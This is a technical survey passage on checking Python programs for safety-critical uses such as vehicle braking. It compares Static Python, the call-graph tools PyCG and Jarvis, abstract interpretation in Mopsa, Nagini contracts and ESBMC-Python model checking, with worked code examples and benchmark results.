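Static Python, Instagram's restricted form of Python, adds the run-time checks that ordinary Python lacks. When untyped code calls a typed function, the function first checks its arguments. In the example above, `stopping_distance` would reject the text "20". The program would still stop with an error, but the same check would also catch the version that returns "2020".

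Dictionaries and lists are harder to handle because checking every entry of a large dictionary on every call would be slow. Static Python therefore offers two kinds of type. With a shallow type such as `Dict[str, int]`, the function checks only that it has received a dictionary, and typed code checks each value when it reads it. With a concrete type such as `CheckedDict[str, int]`, the dictionary rejects any entry of the wrong type, so typed code can read from it without further checks. But a function that expects a `CheckedDict` rejects an ordinary dictionary even if its contents are correct, so programmers who adopt the concrete type may have to change every place that creates a dictionary for that function.

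These rules are hard to get right, as Lu and colleagues found when they modelled the language in PLT Redex, a tool for defining and testing programming languages. They ran randomly generated programs and 265 of Static Python's own tests on the model. Their 26 bug reports covered the 21 significant issues and five minor ones, such as confusing messages. They could exploit one of the soundness bugs to crash the interpreter with a memory fault.

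Instagram's engineers have fixed all five soundness bugs found in Static Python. In one, Static Python accepted a function that was annotated as returning a string but could leave a loop early and return `None`. The test suite listed this acceptance as the correct result, so rerunning it would never have exposed the error.

By December 2021 they had converted 541 modules of the web server, 124 by hand and 417 by changing a code generator. Only nine modules used concrete types. More than 30,000 names crossed between typed and untyped modules, so the checks at that boundary protected a lot of code. Conversion could also expose bugs that Pyre, Meta's ordinary type checker, had missed, such as a value of type `Any` that did not have the type the receiving code expected.

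Instagram's experience suggests that enforced types are practical for a large program that engineers convert piece by piece. It is weaker evidence for vehicle software, because a web server can abandon a request when a check fails and move on to the next. A braking controller would need a safe response to every check that might fail, or a proof that none will.

### Call graphs and the calls they miss

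An engineer who wants to prove something about a braking function also needs to know which other functions it can reach. PyCG, a tool by Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *PyCG*, works this out from the source code. Their main example is a small encryption program, which reduces to this:

```python
def apply(msg, func):
    return func(msg)

secret = apply("hello", encrypt)
plain = apply(secret, decrypt)
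```

The name `func` does not belong to any one function, so PyCG has to find out what it can refer to:

1. It translates the program into a simpler language of assignments, calls, definitions and imports.
2. It goes through the program and records which names may refer to which objects, in what Salis and colleagues call an assignment graph. The first call to `apply` links `func` to `encrypt`, and the second links it to `decrypt`.
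3. It repeats this until it finds no new links.
4. For each call, it follows the links from the called name. The call `func(msg)` can therefore reach `encrypt` or `decrypt`, and the call graph shows both.

Two earlier tools, Pyan and Depends, missed both calls because they did not track functions passed as arguments. PyCG keeps its analysis fast by ignoring loops and conditions, and takes about 0.38 seconds per thousand lines of code.

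On real packages, about 99.2% of the calls in PyCG's call graphs were real (its precision), but the graphs included only about 69.9% of the calls they should have (its recall). PyCG missed some very ordinary code, including `with` statements and calls to built-in methods such as `split`, according to *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023).

That paper presents Jarvis, a tool that takes the order of statements into account. Its recall was 0.82 in one setting and 0.66 in another. When the analysis included both an application and the libraries it depends on, precision fell to 0.35 for Jarvis and 0.19 for PyCG, so about four in five of the calls PyCG reported were false. Machine-learning programs depend heavily on libraries, so the whole-program figures are probably more relevant to them.

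Call-graph tools do much better on small test programs. On PyCG's own set of 112, PyCG found every call in 103 programs and reported no false calls in 111. *CPyGraph*, the bytecode analyser from 2026, got the same scores, and it found every expected fact on its developers' benchmark. These results show that a tool can handle Python's features one at a time. PyCG's 69.9% on real packages suggests how much worse a tool can do when programs combine those features.

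A call graph tool with a soundness proof can still miss calls if real programs break the proof's assumptions. *NoCFG* (2021) includes a formal proof that its method misses no calls, but on five real projects it found only 89.01% of the calls made during the projects' tests. The tool did not support reflection, which lets a program look up its own functions and attributes by name. The true percentage may be lower, since tests rarely exercise every call in a program. *DyPyBench* (2024) provides a larger collection of ready-to-run projects for the same kind of comparison.

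A missed call in a call graph can do more harm to a safety argument than a false one. Suppose an engineer claims that no code reachable from the braking loop writes to disk, a requirement that exists because a slow disk could delay the brakes. A false call may lead the engineer to waste an afternoon inspecting a function that the loop never runs. But if the graph misses a call to a logging function that does write to disk, the analysis may appear to confirm the false claim, with nothing in the tool's output to indicate the error.

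Misses also compound along a chain of calls. If misses were independent, a tool with 70% recall would find every call in a three-call chain only about a third of the time. Salis and colleagues built PyCG for purposes such as warning developers that their program calls a vulnerable library function, and finding most calls is already useful for that. To argue that a function can never run, an engineer needs all the calls, or at least a list of those the tool could not resolve, to examine by hand.

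## Proving the absence of run-time errors: experiments with abstract interpretation

A type checker finds some type faults and a call-graph tool finds most calls, but neither can show that a program will never stop with an uncaught exception. To show that, a tool must account for every possible execution. Abstract interpretation does this by running the program on approximate sets of possible values instead of single values. In straight-line code such as the three-line `weight` function, an analyser needs to visit each line only once. Loops take more work because they may repeat any number of times.

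### Intervals in a loop

This program counts to ten and then divides by the count:

```python
n = 0
while n < 10:
    n = n + 1
share = 100 / n
```

An analyser that tracks ranges, as in the `weight` example, needs an interval for `n` that is correct at the top of the loop on every pass. It finds one as follows:

1. When the program reaches the loop, `n` is 0, so the interval is 0 to 0.
2. The body turns 0 into 1. The analyser combines this with the starting value and gets 0 to 1.
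3. Further passes give 0 to 2, then 0 to 3, and eventually 0 to 10.
4. On the next pass, the loop condition lets only 0 to 9 into the body, which produces 1 to 10. Combined with the starting value, that is 0 to 10 again. Nothing has changed, so the interval covers every pass.
5. The program leaves the loop only when `n` is at least 10, so `n` must be exactly 10 and the division is safe.

If the limit were a million, the analyser would need about a million passes, and with an unknown limit it might never finish. Designers therefore use widening, which sets a bound to infinity if it keeps growing. In this program, the interval 0 to 1 would become 0 to infinity, and one more pass would confirm that this covers every value `n` can take in the loop. After the loop, the analysis would show only that `n` is at least 10. This excludes zero, so the analyser can still prove the division safe. But if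 the next line used `n` to pick an item from a list of eleven, the analyser would raise a false alarm. An extra pass without widening recovers the exact value here, though not in every program.

Intervals also ignore any connection between variables. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2024), in *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers*, give the example of a C loop that adds 1 to both `x` and `y` on each pass, with `x` starting at 0 and `y` at −1. The loop condition limits `x`, so intervals can prove that `x` cannot overflow. Nothing limits `y` directly, so with intervals the analyser raises a false alarm. Polyhedra, which describe variables by linear inequalities between them, capture that `y` never exceeds `x`, so the analyser can prove both additions safe. Selectivity, the share of checks that an analyser proves safe, rises from 50% to 100% in this example.

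### Values whose type is unknown

An analyser can apply interval arithmetic to `n + 1` only if the plus sign means ordinary addition. In 2018, Fromherz and colleagues addressed this by keeping a separate description of each variable for every type it might hold. For example, `n` might be `None` or an integer from 10 to 100. If the program returns early when `n` is `None`, only the integers remain after that line, and the analyser can prove that a later call to `range(n)` is safe.

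Fromherz and colleagues also had to handle generators, functions that supply values one at a time and pause in between. If a generator can supply ten values and the program asks for only five, Python never raises `StopIteration`, the exception for a generator that has run out. Intervals can't express how many values the program has taken, so an analyser that uses only intervals reports the exception anyway. They removed this false alarm by adding a hidden counter to each generator and tracking how the counter relates to the loop variables.

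Their prototype was precise on the limited code it could handle. Of 97 unit tests from CPython's own test suite, it proved 40 correct and raised false alarms in two. The other 55 used built-in functions it did not support. They also analysed three benchmark programs, about 270 lines in all, using different ways to describe the possible values of numeric variables. With intervals, the analysis took under three seconds and raised five false alarms. With octagons, a restricted form of polyhedra, it raised three but took ten minutes. With full polyhedra, it proved two of the programs correct in under five seconds but had not finished the third after half an hour.

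### How Mopsa analyses objects, exceptions and calls

In 2020, Monat and colleagues published an analysis that tracks types but not values, which let them try it on longer programs. They built it in Mopsa, a framework for writing analysers.

Mopsa maps each variable to the set of objects it may refer to. A second map describes the heap, the memory where those objects are stored, and gives each object's class, the attributes it may have and the attributes it certainly has. If a program adds `speed` to an object in only one branch of an `if`, Mopsa lists `speed` only among the attributes the object may have, so reading it afterwards could raise an `AttributeError`.

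A loop can create any number of objects, so Mopsa groups those created at the same line but keeps the newest one separate. Without this separation, a constructor's assignment to `self.speed` might apply to any object in the group, so Mopsa could never prove that a particular object has the attribute. It would then raise a false alarm almost every time the program read `self.speed`.

Mopsa also keeps a separate description of the program's state for each way control can leave its normal path, such as a `return`, a `break` or a particular exception. When the analysis reaches a handler for an exception, the state for that exception rejoins the normal path. If an exception has no handler, Mopsa reports it as uncaught.

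A function from the standard library, slightly shortened here, shows how these parts work together. It takes a file path in one of several forms and returns it as text or bytes:

```python
def fspath(p):
    if isinstance(p, (str, bytes)):
        return p
    if hasattr(p, "fspath"):
        text = p.fspath()
        if isinstance(text, (str, bytes)):
            return text
    raise TypeError

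class Path:
    def fspath(self): return 42

target = "/dev" if absolute else Path()
result = fspath(target)
```

The `Path` class is deliberately faulty, because its method returns a number. Mopsa analyses the last line in these steps:

1. The variable `target` may be text or a `Path` object, so Mopsa analyses the body of `fspath` with both possibilities for `p`.
2. The first test separates them. If `p` is text, the function returns it.
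3. If `p` is a `Path` object, the heap map shows that its class has a method called `fspath`, so the `hasattr` test succeeds. Mopsa analyses that method and finds that it returns an integer.
4. An integer fails the next test, so this path reaches `raise TypeError`, and Mopsa stores the state under that exception.
5. After the call, either `result` is text or the program has raised a `TypeError`. Nothing catches the exception, so Mopsa reports it.

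The report is correct. A call to `fspath("/tmp")` on another line would cause no alarm, because Mopsa analyses the function again for each call, using the types of that call's arguments. This is precise, but slow when a program calls the same functions many times.

Mopsa saves time by caching the result of analysing a function and reusing it when everything in the program's state has the same types as before. This works better for types than for values, since a counter that goes from 0 to 1 to 2 changes value but keeps the same type. On one benchmark, the cache and a more efficient way of recording exceptions cut the analysis time from 8.2 minutes to 15 seconds.

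### Results on 22 programs

Monat and colleagues tested Mopsa on 22 programs. Twelve came from CPython's performance benchmarks, five from the tests of another research tool, and two were parts of PathPicker, a command-line utility from Facebook. The remaining three were tiny tests written for the experiment. The largest program had 2,562 lines, and Mopsa analysed it in 46 seconds. All the programs were correct, so every alarm was false. Thirteen programs had no false alarms in the main count, and the other nine had these:

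| Program | Lines | Time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 461 | 15 s | 32 |
| hexiom | 674 | 22 s | 25 |
| choose (PathPicker) | 2,562 | 46 s | 17 |
| processInput (PathPicker) | 1,417 | 4.8 s | 7 |
| raytrace | 411 | 1.5 s | 7 |
| richards | 426 | 5.0 s | 2 |
| scimark | 416 | 0.55 s | 2 |
| nbody | 157 | 0.80 s | 1 |
| spectral_norm | 74 | 0.19 s | 1 |

The count leaves out alarms about list positions, dictionary keys and the unpacking of lists into variables. Mopsa's type analysis doesn't track list lengths, so it must assume that any list access may be out of range. The benchmark regex_v8 has no false alarms in the main count, but in a second study from the same year the type analysis raised 2,053 alarms about list positions in it.

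To test soundness, Monat and colleagues put one type error into each program by storing text in a variable meant for an integer. Mopsa caught every error. Pytype, the checker that Google uses on its own code, missed the error in six programs, although it supported much more of the language and its libraries than the other tools. Monat and colleagues call the test simplistic, and it can reveal that a tool is unsound but can't prove that one is sound. The argument that Mopsa is sound relies on a mathematical proof about its design, which doesn't rule out implementation bugs. Such a bug made the 2018 prototype miss the planted error in one program.

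Mopsa's soundness claim excludes `eval`, recursion and some other features, but its treatment of libraries is a more serious limit. Much of Python's standard library is C code, which the 2020 analysis could not process. Mopsa instead used stubs from Typeshed, a public collection of type annotations. A stub gives the types of a function's arguments and result but not the exceptions it may raise. Mopsa checked the arguments, then assumed that the function returned the stated type and had no other effect. For example, a function that reads a configuration file may raise an exception if the file is malformed, but Mopsa would not report it. An engineer who relied on a clean result would have to check the library calls separately.

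### What tracking values adds

In the second study, Monat and colleagues measured how many false alarms Mopsa could avoid if it also tracked values. This program is adapted from their example:

```python
class Reading:
    def __init__(self, metres):
        if metres < 0: raise ValueError
        self.metres = metres

log = [Reading(2), Reading(1), Reading(3), Reading(5)]
total = 0
for i in range(len(log)):
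    total += log[i].metres
mean = total // (i + 1)
```

When Mopsa tracks only types, it raises seven false alarms. Four are for `ValueError`, one for each reading, because an integer might be negative. Another is for a list index out of range. The other two are for the last line, where `i` might be undefined if the loop never runs, and `i + 1` might be zero. All seven disappear once Mopsa also tracks that the list has four items and that the readings lie between 1 and 5.

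On 14 of the 22 programs, tracking values cut the total number of alarms from 2,924 to 392. The analysis took 13 minutes instead of 4 and used about three times as much memory. Alarms about list positions fell from 2,214 to 228, but all 59 alarms about types and attributes remained.

Types alone were evidently enough to work out which methods these programs call. Most of the remaining false alarms were about list positions, which can be just as hard to check in a statically typed language such as Java. Dynamic typing, which Bloomfield and colleagues blamed for the difficulty of analysing Python, accounted for at most about one false alarm in seven here. However, these programs were small and rarely mixed types, so other code might give a different result.

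One alarm for every 24 lines is still a lot for an engineer to examine. Monat and colleagues' 2024 paper reports selectivities of 97.7% to 100% for the same programs, but the largest has 91,417 checks, so even at 99.76% about 220 remain unproved. Mopsa counts a check again for each chain of calls that leads to it, so these figures don't translate directly into lines of code.

### Errors in C code beneath Python

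Machine-learning programs do most of their arithmetic in native extensions, and an analysis that relies on stubs for these extensions cannot find errors inside them. In *A Multilanguage Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions*, Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné report that about one in five of the 200 most downloaded Python libraries on GitHub contains C code. The version of Mopsa they presented in 2021 analyzes both the Python and C source. It follows the program from one language into the other and back, using the same numeric abstractions for both.

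Their main example is a small C extension that defines a counter. It stores the count as a C `int`, which usually has 32 bits. The method `incr` adds its argument to the count, or adds 1 if there is no argument. A Python program uses the counter like this:

```python
c = Counter()
c.incr(2**p - 1)
c.incr()
r = c.counter
```

The result should be 2 to the power `p`, but it is correct only for small values of `p`:

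| Value of `p` | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 2 to the power `p`, which is correct |
| 31 | −2,147,483,648, with no error |
| 32 and above | `OverflowError` |

When `p` is 31, the first call stores 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. The second call adds 1, and the count wraps around to the smallest, −2,147,483,648. When `p` is 32 or more, the argument doesn't fit in a C `int`, so converting it from Python raises an exception. Mopsa reports both kinds of error and proves that the program is safe if `p` is between 0 and 30.

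Bloomfield and colleagues' statement that Python prevents overflow is therefore true of Python's own integers but not of Python programs in general. The difference matters for machine learning because NumPy arrays store numbers in a fixed number of bits and, as NumPy's documentation warns, can overflow. Images often use 8 bits for the brightness of each pixel, which allows values from 0 to 255. If a script tries to brighten such training images by adding 100 to every pixel in a NumPy array, a pixel with the value 200 becomes 44, so the brightest areas become darker and Python raises no exception.

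Overflow is one of several common faults at the boundary between Python and C. Monat and colleagues cite a study by Hu and Zhang that also lists wrong type conversions, C functions that signal a failure without setting an exception, and reference-counting errors. CPython uses reference counts to decide when to free memory. Mopsa can't detect errors in these counts, so it may miss C code that frees an object too early.

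### Results on six libraries

Monat and colleagues ran this version of Mopsa on six popular libraries from GitHub that combine C and Python. An analyser that follows calls needs a program that makes some, so they used each library's own tests:

| Library | Lines of C and Python | Tests analysed | C checks proved safe | Python checks proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 1,397 | 15 of 15 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 19 s |
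| ahocorasick | 4,877 | 46 of 92 | 93.1% | 98.0% | 59 s |
| levenshtein | 5,798 | 17 of 17 | 79.9% | 93.2% | 1.6 min |
| cdistance | 2,345 | 28 of 28 | 95.3% | 98.3% | 1.9 min |
| llist | 4,515 | 167 of 194 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 4.3 min |
| bitarray | 5,841 | 159 of 216 | 96.3% | 94.6% | 4.6 min |

Mopsa analysed each library in under five minutes. It also found some known bugs, including functions in bitarray that signalled an error without setting an exception. Monat and colleagues did not check whether any of the other alarms pointed to new bugs.

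The lowest figure, 79.9% for levenshtein, leaves over 600 C checks unproved. Many of these alarms share a cause, because the library's loops read several fields of the same array entry. Intervals can't express that the entry's position is within the array, so Mopsa may raise an alarm for each field. Relational descriptions such as polyhedra could remove these alarms, but they were too slow for real libraries.

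These proofs cover only the calls that the tests make. If a test searches for one short word, Mopsa proves that search safe but doesn't prove the library safe for every word. Monat and colleagues wanted to analyse whole applications, but the ones they found had no clear starting point or depended on large libraries such as NumPy, which Mopsa couldn't handle. Most machine-learning programs in Python use NumPy or a similar library, so Mopsa couldn't yet analyse the programs that concerned Bloomfield and colleagues.

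Even a program with no run-time errors can compute the wrong result. The libraries' tests contained 1,419 assertions about what the code should do, and Mopsa proved 450 of them. In the noise library, which generates random textures, Mopsa proved nearly every operation safe but none of the 21 assertions. These assertions require the results to lie between −1 and 1.

### Coverage of the language

In a comparison of formal definitions of Python, Köhl independently tested how much of the language Mopsa supports by running it on the same 536 test programs as the definitions. Mopsa passed 138, failed 106 and did not support the other 292.

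The failures are hard to interpret. Each test checks a result with assertions, and Köhl counted a test as failed if Mopsa warned that an assertion might not hold. One test loops over the numbers 5 and 6 and then asserts that the loop variable is 6. An analyser that tracks only the variable's type, or only the range 5 to 6, has to warn that the assertion may fail, even if its model of the loop is correct. Köhl points out that a failure therefore doesn't show that Mopsa models Python incorrectly. He did not investigate which failures came from approximation and which from mistakes in the model.

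The unsupported tests are clearer evidence that Mopsa's coverage of Python is incomplete. They make up more than half of the suite, and 153 of them caused an internal error in Mopsa. The suite tests individual features of Python, including obscure ones, so Mopsa might handle ordinary programs better.

### Mopsa since 2021

Development of the Python analyses has largely stopped. According to the README for MOPSA 1.2, the C analysis is actively developed, while the Python and combined analyses "work on real-world examples, but are not actively developed". The combined analysis needs Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2024. *MOPSA 1.2 released!* (Miné, 2025) announced this version in July 2025, and it was still the newest release on MOPSA's home page in September 2026. According to that page, the tool may not be ready for production.

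Nearly all the changes in Mopsa's change log for versions 1.1 and 1.2 concern C or the shared framework. Python received a few small fixes, such as a correction to how Mopsa handles `except`. Mopsa's Python analysis is also useful for teaching. *Try-Mopsa* (Monat, 2025) presents a version that runs in a web browser and can analyse the `fspath` example in about half a second.

Monat and colleagues' 2024 paper explains why an analyser like this takes a lot of work to maintain. Mopsa had grown to nearly 88,000 lines of code by 2025, and a change to one part can make the analysis of another unsound or less precise. To detect this, its developers rerun Mopsa on all the open-source projects from their past experiments and compare the results. When Mopsa crashes on a large program, they use a tool that deletes pieces of the program until only a few lines are left that still cause the crash. In one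 case, it reduced 28,737 lines to 18. This usually takes less than twelve hours, so it can run overnight, and it saves the developers a lot of manual work. The three developers remark that maintenance "is not the main purpose of academic jobs".

Python adds to this burden because a new version appears every year, and someone has to update the analyser's model of the language and its libraries. The vendor of a commercial C analyser such as Polyspace can pay for this work from sales. Mopsa began with a European research grant that ran from 2016 to 2021, and has since depended on other research grants. The European Commission's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* covers the twelve months to November 2021, and the study of C extensions appeared that year. Mopsa's developers have not said that the end of the grant caused the shift towards C. The C analysis has continued to bring academic recognition,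 and in 2024 it won a category of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers.

Bloomfield and colleagues said that nobody had an incentive to invent formal analyses for Python. Research funding was evidently enough of an incentive to invent one, but not to maintain it or extend it to NumPy.

Other researchers continue to build Python analysers, often for security. *PyFlow* (Yao, Gu and Yan, 2026) presents a framework that follows data through a program's function calls, and applies it to taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted input can reach a sensitive operation such as a database query. Among nine tools on a synthetic benchmark, PyFlow found the largest share of the flaws and had the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms. This helps a security team, which benefits from every flaw it finds, but a safety engineer also needs to know whether any flaws remain.

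## Checking Python against specifications with solvers

Mopsa can prove that a program never stops with an uncaught exception, but it proved fewer than a third of the libraries' assertions about what the code should do. Other tools start from such assertions. The programmer writes a specification, the tool turns program and specification into logical formulas, and an SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy them. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, which means that the solver has built-in rules for numbers, arrays and similar data.)

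This function raises a car's speed one unit at a time until it reaches either the requested speed or the maximum:

```python
def limit(want: int, top: int) -> int:
    speed = 0
    while speed < want and speed < top:
        speed = speed + 1
    return speed
```

If `top` is not negative, the result should be between 0 and `top`. If the programmer types `speed <= top` by mistake, the car can exceed the maximum by 1. A real limiter would not need a loop, but this example includes one because the tools differ most in how they handle loops.

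### Contracts and proofs in Nagini

Nagini, from ETH Zurich, is a deductive verifier, which derives logical conditions from a program and its specification and then proves them. The programmer writes the specification as calls to special functions inside the Python code:

```python
def limit(want: int, top: int) -> int:
    Requires(top >= 0)
    Ensures(0 <= Result() and Result() <= top)
    speed = 0
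    while speed < want and speed < top:
        Invariant(0 <= speed and speed <= top)
        speed = speed + 1
    return speed
```

`Requires` gives a precondition, which every caller must meet. `Ensures` gives a postcondition, which the function promises in return. `Invariant` gives a fact that must hold every time the program is about to test the loop condition. For this function, Nagini has to prove three things:

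1. The invariant holds at the start. If `top` is at least 0, then 0 lies between 0 and `top`.
2. Each pass preserves it. If `speed` is in the range and the loop test succeeds, `speed` is less than `top`, so `speed + 1` is still in the range.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition.

The solver searches for values that break one of these conditions. No such values exist for the correct function. With the `<=` mistake, the second condition fails when `speed` and `top` are both 30, because the loop runs once more and produces 31. The proof takes no longer for a maximum of a million than for a maximum of ten, since the solver never runs the loop. However, the programmer has to find the invariant, which Mopsa would try to infer automatically.

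When Nagini checks a function that calls `limit`, it uses only `limit`'s contract. It proves that `top` is not negative at that call, then assumes that the result is in the range. New code therefore does not invalidate proofs about existing functions. However, Nagini must check statements outside any function again after every change, because importing a Python module runs them.

A proof shows only that the code meets its contract, and the contract may be too weak. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy the contract above, but the car would never move. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), language models write Nagini contracts from requirements, and a model reviews whether each contract matches its requirement. The contract above also doesn't require the loop to end. The programmer can add that requirement with `MustTerminate(top - speed)`, which names a quantity that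 must shrink on every pass and can't shrink for ever.

### Permissions for shared data

The variables in `limit` belong to one call, so nothing else can change them. An object's attributes are different, because another thread or another function may hold the same object. Nagini deals with this through permissions:

```python
def speed_up(car: Car) -> None:
    Requires(Acc(car.speed))
    Ensures(Acc(car.speed))
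    Ensures(car.speed == Old(car.speed) + 1)
    car.speed = car.speed + 1
```

`Acc(car.speed)` stands for permission to read and write that attribute, and `Old` refers to its value before the call. Each attribute of each object has only one such permission. While `speed_up` holds it, no other thread can read or write `car.speed`, so two threads can't lose an update, and Nagini rejects programs in which they might.

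Permissions also cover attributes that a program adds while it runs. Before an attribute is first assigned, a constructor holds a weaker permission that allows the program to create the attribute but not read it. The first assignment creates the permission to read it. The proof therefore fails if the program reads a missing attribute, and Mopsa would raise an alarm for the same error.

### What Nagini accepts and what it has checked

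Nagini first runs Mypy and rejects any program with type errors. It requires annotations on parameters and return values, and supports Mypy's type system except for `Any`. It then translates the program into Viper, an intermediate language designed for verification, and Viper's tools produce the formulas for the solver. If a proof fails, Nagini reports the line of Python responsible.

This removes most of the difficulty with `a + b`, since the types are known before the proof begins. Nagini also simplifies the language. Reading an attribute in Python can call several special methods, and modelling them all would probably make automatic proof infeasible, so Nagini assumes their normal behaviour and reports an error if a program overrides them. It does not support reflection or code generated at run time. Its soundness depends on rejecting whatever it does not model, just as C analysers exclude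 `longjmp`. This restriction is more limiting for ordinary Python, because most functions lack the annotations that Nagini needs.

Nagini's developers evaluated it in 2018 on standard algorithms from the internet, examples translated from other verifiers, and a class from SCION, an internet architecture designed to be more secure and partly implemented in Python at the time. They proved, for example, that a binary search tree stays sorted. Nagini found an error in the SCION class and verified all the other examples. The developers had chosen the algorithms from the internet to avoid dynamic features and external libraries, so those results are weak evidence of how Nagini handles code that uses either. The SCION class is better evidence because its programmers wrote it to run a network. ETH Zurich's *Nagini* package page described the tool as part of a wider project to verify SCION.

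Libraries need contracts too. A programmer can write them in a stub file, and Nagini assumes they are correct. A wrong contract for a camera library could therefore lead to a valid proof of a false statement.

Numbers with fractions are a more basic obstacle for machine learning. By default, Nagini treats floating-point numbers as opaque values, and according to the README of ETH Zurich's *Nagini* "essentially nothing can be proved about them". One option treats them as exact real numbers instead. That makes proofs possible, but some of them will be wrong about the running program:

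```python
def clamp(speed: float, top: float) -> float:
    if speed < 0: return 0.0
    if speed > top: return top
    return speed
```

For real numbers, and a `top` of at least 0, `clamp` always returns a value between 0 and `top`. In CPython, `speed` may also be "not a number", the value that could cause uncontrolled acceleration in the robotics system that Bloomfield and colleagues cited. Both comparisons are then false, so `clamp` returns "not a number" to whatever controls the motor. A second option models 32-bit floating-point numbers exactly, although Python's normally have 64 bits. This option usually leads to very long running times or no answer.

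Nagini can prove some properties of control logic without reasoning about arithmetic. For example, if a program brakes when a network's confidence exceeds 0.5, Nagini can't determine which confidences pass the test, but it can prove that both branches issue a permitted command.

Unlike Mopsa's Python analysis, Nagini has kept up with new Python releases. By April 2026, ETH Zurich listed support for running it on Python 3.12 to 3.14.

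### Bounded model checking with ESBMC-Python

Bounded model checking needs no invariants. The tool searches all executions up to a fixed length for one that breaks a property. ESBMC has done this for C since 2009, and Farias, Menezes and colleagues (2024), in *ESBMC-Python*, presented a Python front end for it. To check `limit`, a programmer adds a few lines that call it with unknown inputs:

```python
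want: int = __VERIFIER_nondet_int()
top: int = __VERIFIER_nondet_int()
__ESBMC_assume(top >= 0)
speed: int = limit(want, top)
assert 0 <= speed and speed <= top
```

The first two lines allow any integer, and the third discards negative maximums. ESBMC's *Overview* sets out the stages that follow:

1. Python's own parser turns the file into a syntax tree, which represents the program's statements and expressions as a tree.
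2. The front end fills in missing types. It marks `speed` as an integer because the program assigns 0 to it, and it can also infer types from other variables and from the classes of new objects.
3. ESBMC converts the tree into an intermediate program in which jumps replace loops and branches.
4. It copies the loop body k times and gives each assignment a new variable, so that no variable ever changes its value.
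5. It combines the result with the opposite of the assertion and passes the formula to an SMT solver.

For k = 2, with `w` for `want`, `t` for `top` and `s0`, `s1` and `s2` for the successive speeds, the formula is:

```text
t ≥ 0
and s0 = 0
and s1 = (s0 + 1 if s0 < w and s0 < t, otherwise s0)
and s2 = (s1 + 1 if s1 < w and s1 < t, otherwise s1)
and not (s2 < w and s2 < t)
and not (0 ≤ s2 and s2 ≤ t)
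```

The fifth line keeps only executions that leave the loop within two passes, and the last line requires the result to be out of range. Values that satisfy all six lines would be a counterexample, but none exist. If the loop contains the `<=` mistake, the solver finds `w` = 1 and `t` = 0, for which the function returns 1.

The formula doesn't cover executions with three or more passes. If the maximum were fixed at 30, the faulty loop would exceed it only on the 31st pass, and a search with k = 2 would find nothing. ESBMC can guard against this by checking whether the loop could continue after the last copy. Here the loop could continue, for example when `want` and `top` are both 3, so ESBMC would report that the bound is too small. ESBMC's *Usage* page lists a default bound of 1, so an engineer normally has to choose a larger one.

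### Fast tests and one fault in Ethereum

Farias and colleagues tested ESBMC-Python on 85 programs in 15 groups, each covering a feature such as loops, classes or imports. Some programs contained assertions that should fail. Average times for the groups ranged from 24.5 to 49.1 milliseconds, with an overall average of about 30 milliseconds, and memory use stayed below 27 megabytes. That is fast enough to run the tool every time a programmer saves a file. But the developers wrote the programs to test one feature at a time, so the results don't show how the search grows when loops and branches combine.

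ESBMC-Python also checked the Ethereum consensus specification, the Python description of how computers on that blockchain reach agreement. It checked each function separately with unknown inputs. In the integer square root function, it reported an overflow and a division by zero when the input is the largest possible integer.

The fault arises because the function first adds 1 to its input and halves the sum. In 64-bit unsigned arithmetic, the largest value plus 1 wraps around to 0, so the first estimate of the root is 0, and the next step divides by it. Ethereum's specification uses 64-bit integers, so that limit applies. Ordinary Python integers have no largest value, so the same report about a function that used them would be a false alarm. Farias and colleagues listed unbounded integers as future work. They also called the function on its own, so the result doesn't show that the rest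 of the protocol would ever pass it such a large number.

ESBMC's documentation contains a clearer case of a mismatch with Python. Its first example, adapted here, is meant to show a hidden division by zero:

```python
import random

def share(flag: int, n: int) -> int:
    return n // 10 if flag else 42 // n

flag: int = random.random()
n: int = random.random()
assert share(flag, n) != 1
```

`random` returns a fraction from 0 up to but not including 1. ESBMC's counterexample sets both variables to tiny positive fractions, and ESBMC reports that `n` becomes zero when the program converts it to an integer. CPython ignores the annotations and does no such conversion, so ESBMC has in effect checked a C program that looks like the Python one. In CPython, both values stay above zero, so `flag` counts as true and the program divides by 10 without error. The program can fail only if both calls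 return exactly 0, which is possible but extraordinarily unlikely.

### From bounded search to proof

ESBMC can sometimes remove the bound by k-induction, which adds an argument about an arbitrary point in the loop. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* page describes three checks, which ESBMC repeats with larger values of k until one of them settles the matter:

1. The base case is the bounded search above. If it finds a counterexample, the program has a fault.
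2. The forward condition asks whether every loop must have finished after k passes. If so, the bounded search has covered everything. With a maximum fixed at 30, this succeeds once ESBMC has copied the loop body 30 times.
3. The inductive step starts from arbitrary values instead of the real starting values. It assumes that the property has held for the preceding passes and checks that it must hold after the next one.

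Suppose the property is that `speed` lies between 0 and `top` on every pass. The base case confirms this for the first pass. For the inductive step, the solver may choose any `speed` in that range, but if the loop test succeeds, `speed` is below `top`, so adding 1 keeps it in the range. The property therefore holds for any number of passes. Nagini's second condition uses the same reasoning, but here the programmer didn't have to label the property as an invariant.

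The inductive step often fails for true properties. Suppose the engineer only wants to show that `speed` is never −1. The solver may start the inductive step at −2, which satisfies the assumption, and the next pass gives −1. No real execution reaches −2, but the assumption doesn't rule it out. Assuming the property for more passes doesn't help, because the solver can start at −3 or −4 instead.

Interval analysis solves this case by finding that `speed` starts at 0 and only grows. Once the solver is given the fact that `speed` is at least 0, the inductive step succeeds. *ESBMC*, the 2026 survey, reports that adding such an analysis in version 7.4 let k-induction prove up to 7% more programs correct. A language model can also suggest the missing fact, which ESBMC then checks before using it. According to the survey, k-induction is available for every language ESBMC supports, since they all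 share the intermediate program. However, the published results for Python come from bounded searches.

### Later Python and NumPy support

By May 2026 the front end covered far more of Python than it had in 2024. ESBMC's *Supported Features* page lists exceptions, inheritance, dictionaries, lambda expressions and most of the `math` module. Many everyday constructs were still missing, including loops over tuples, set comprehensions and sorting with a key, according to ESBMC's *Limitations* page.

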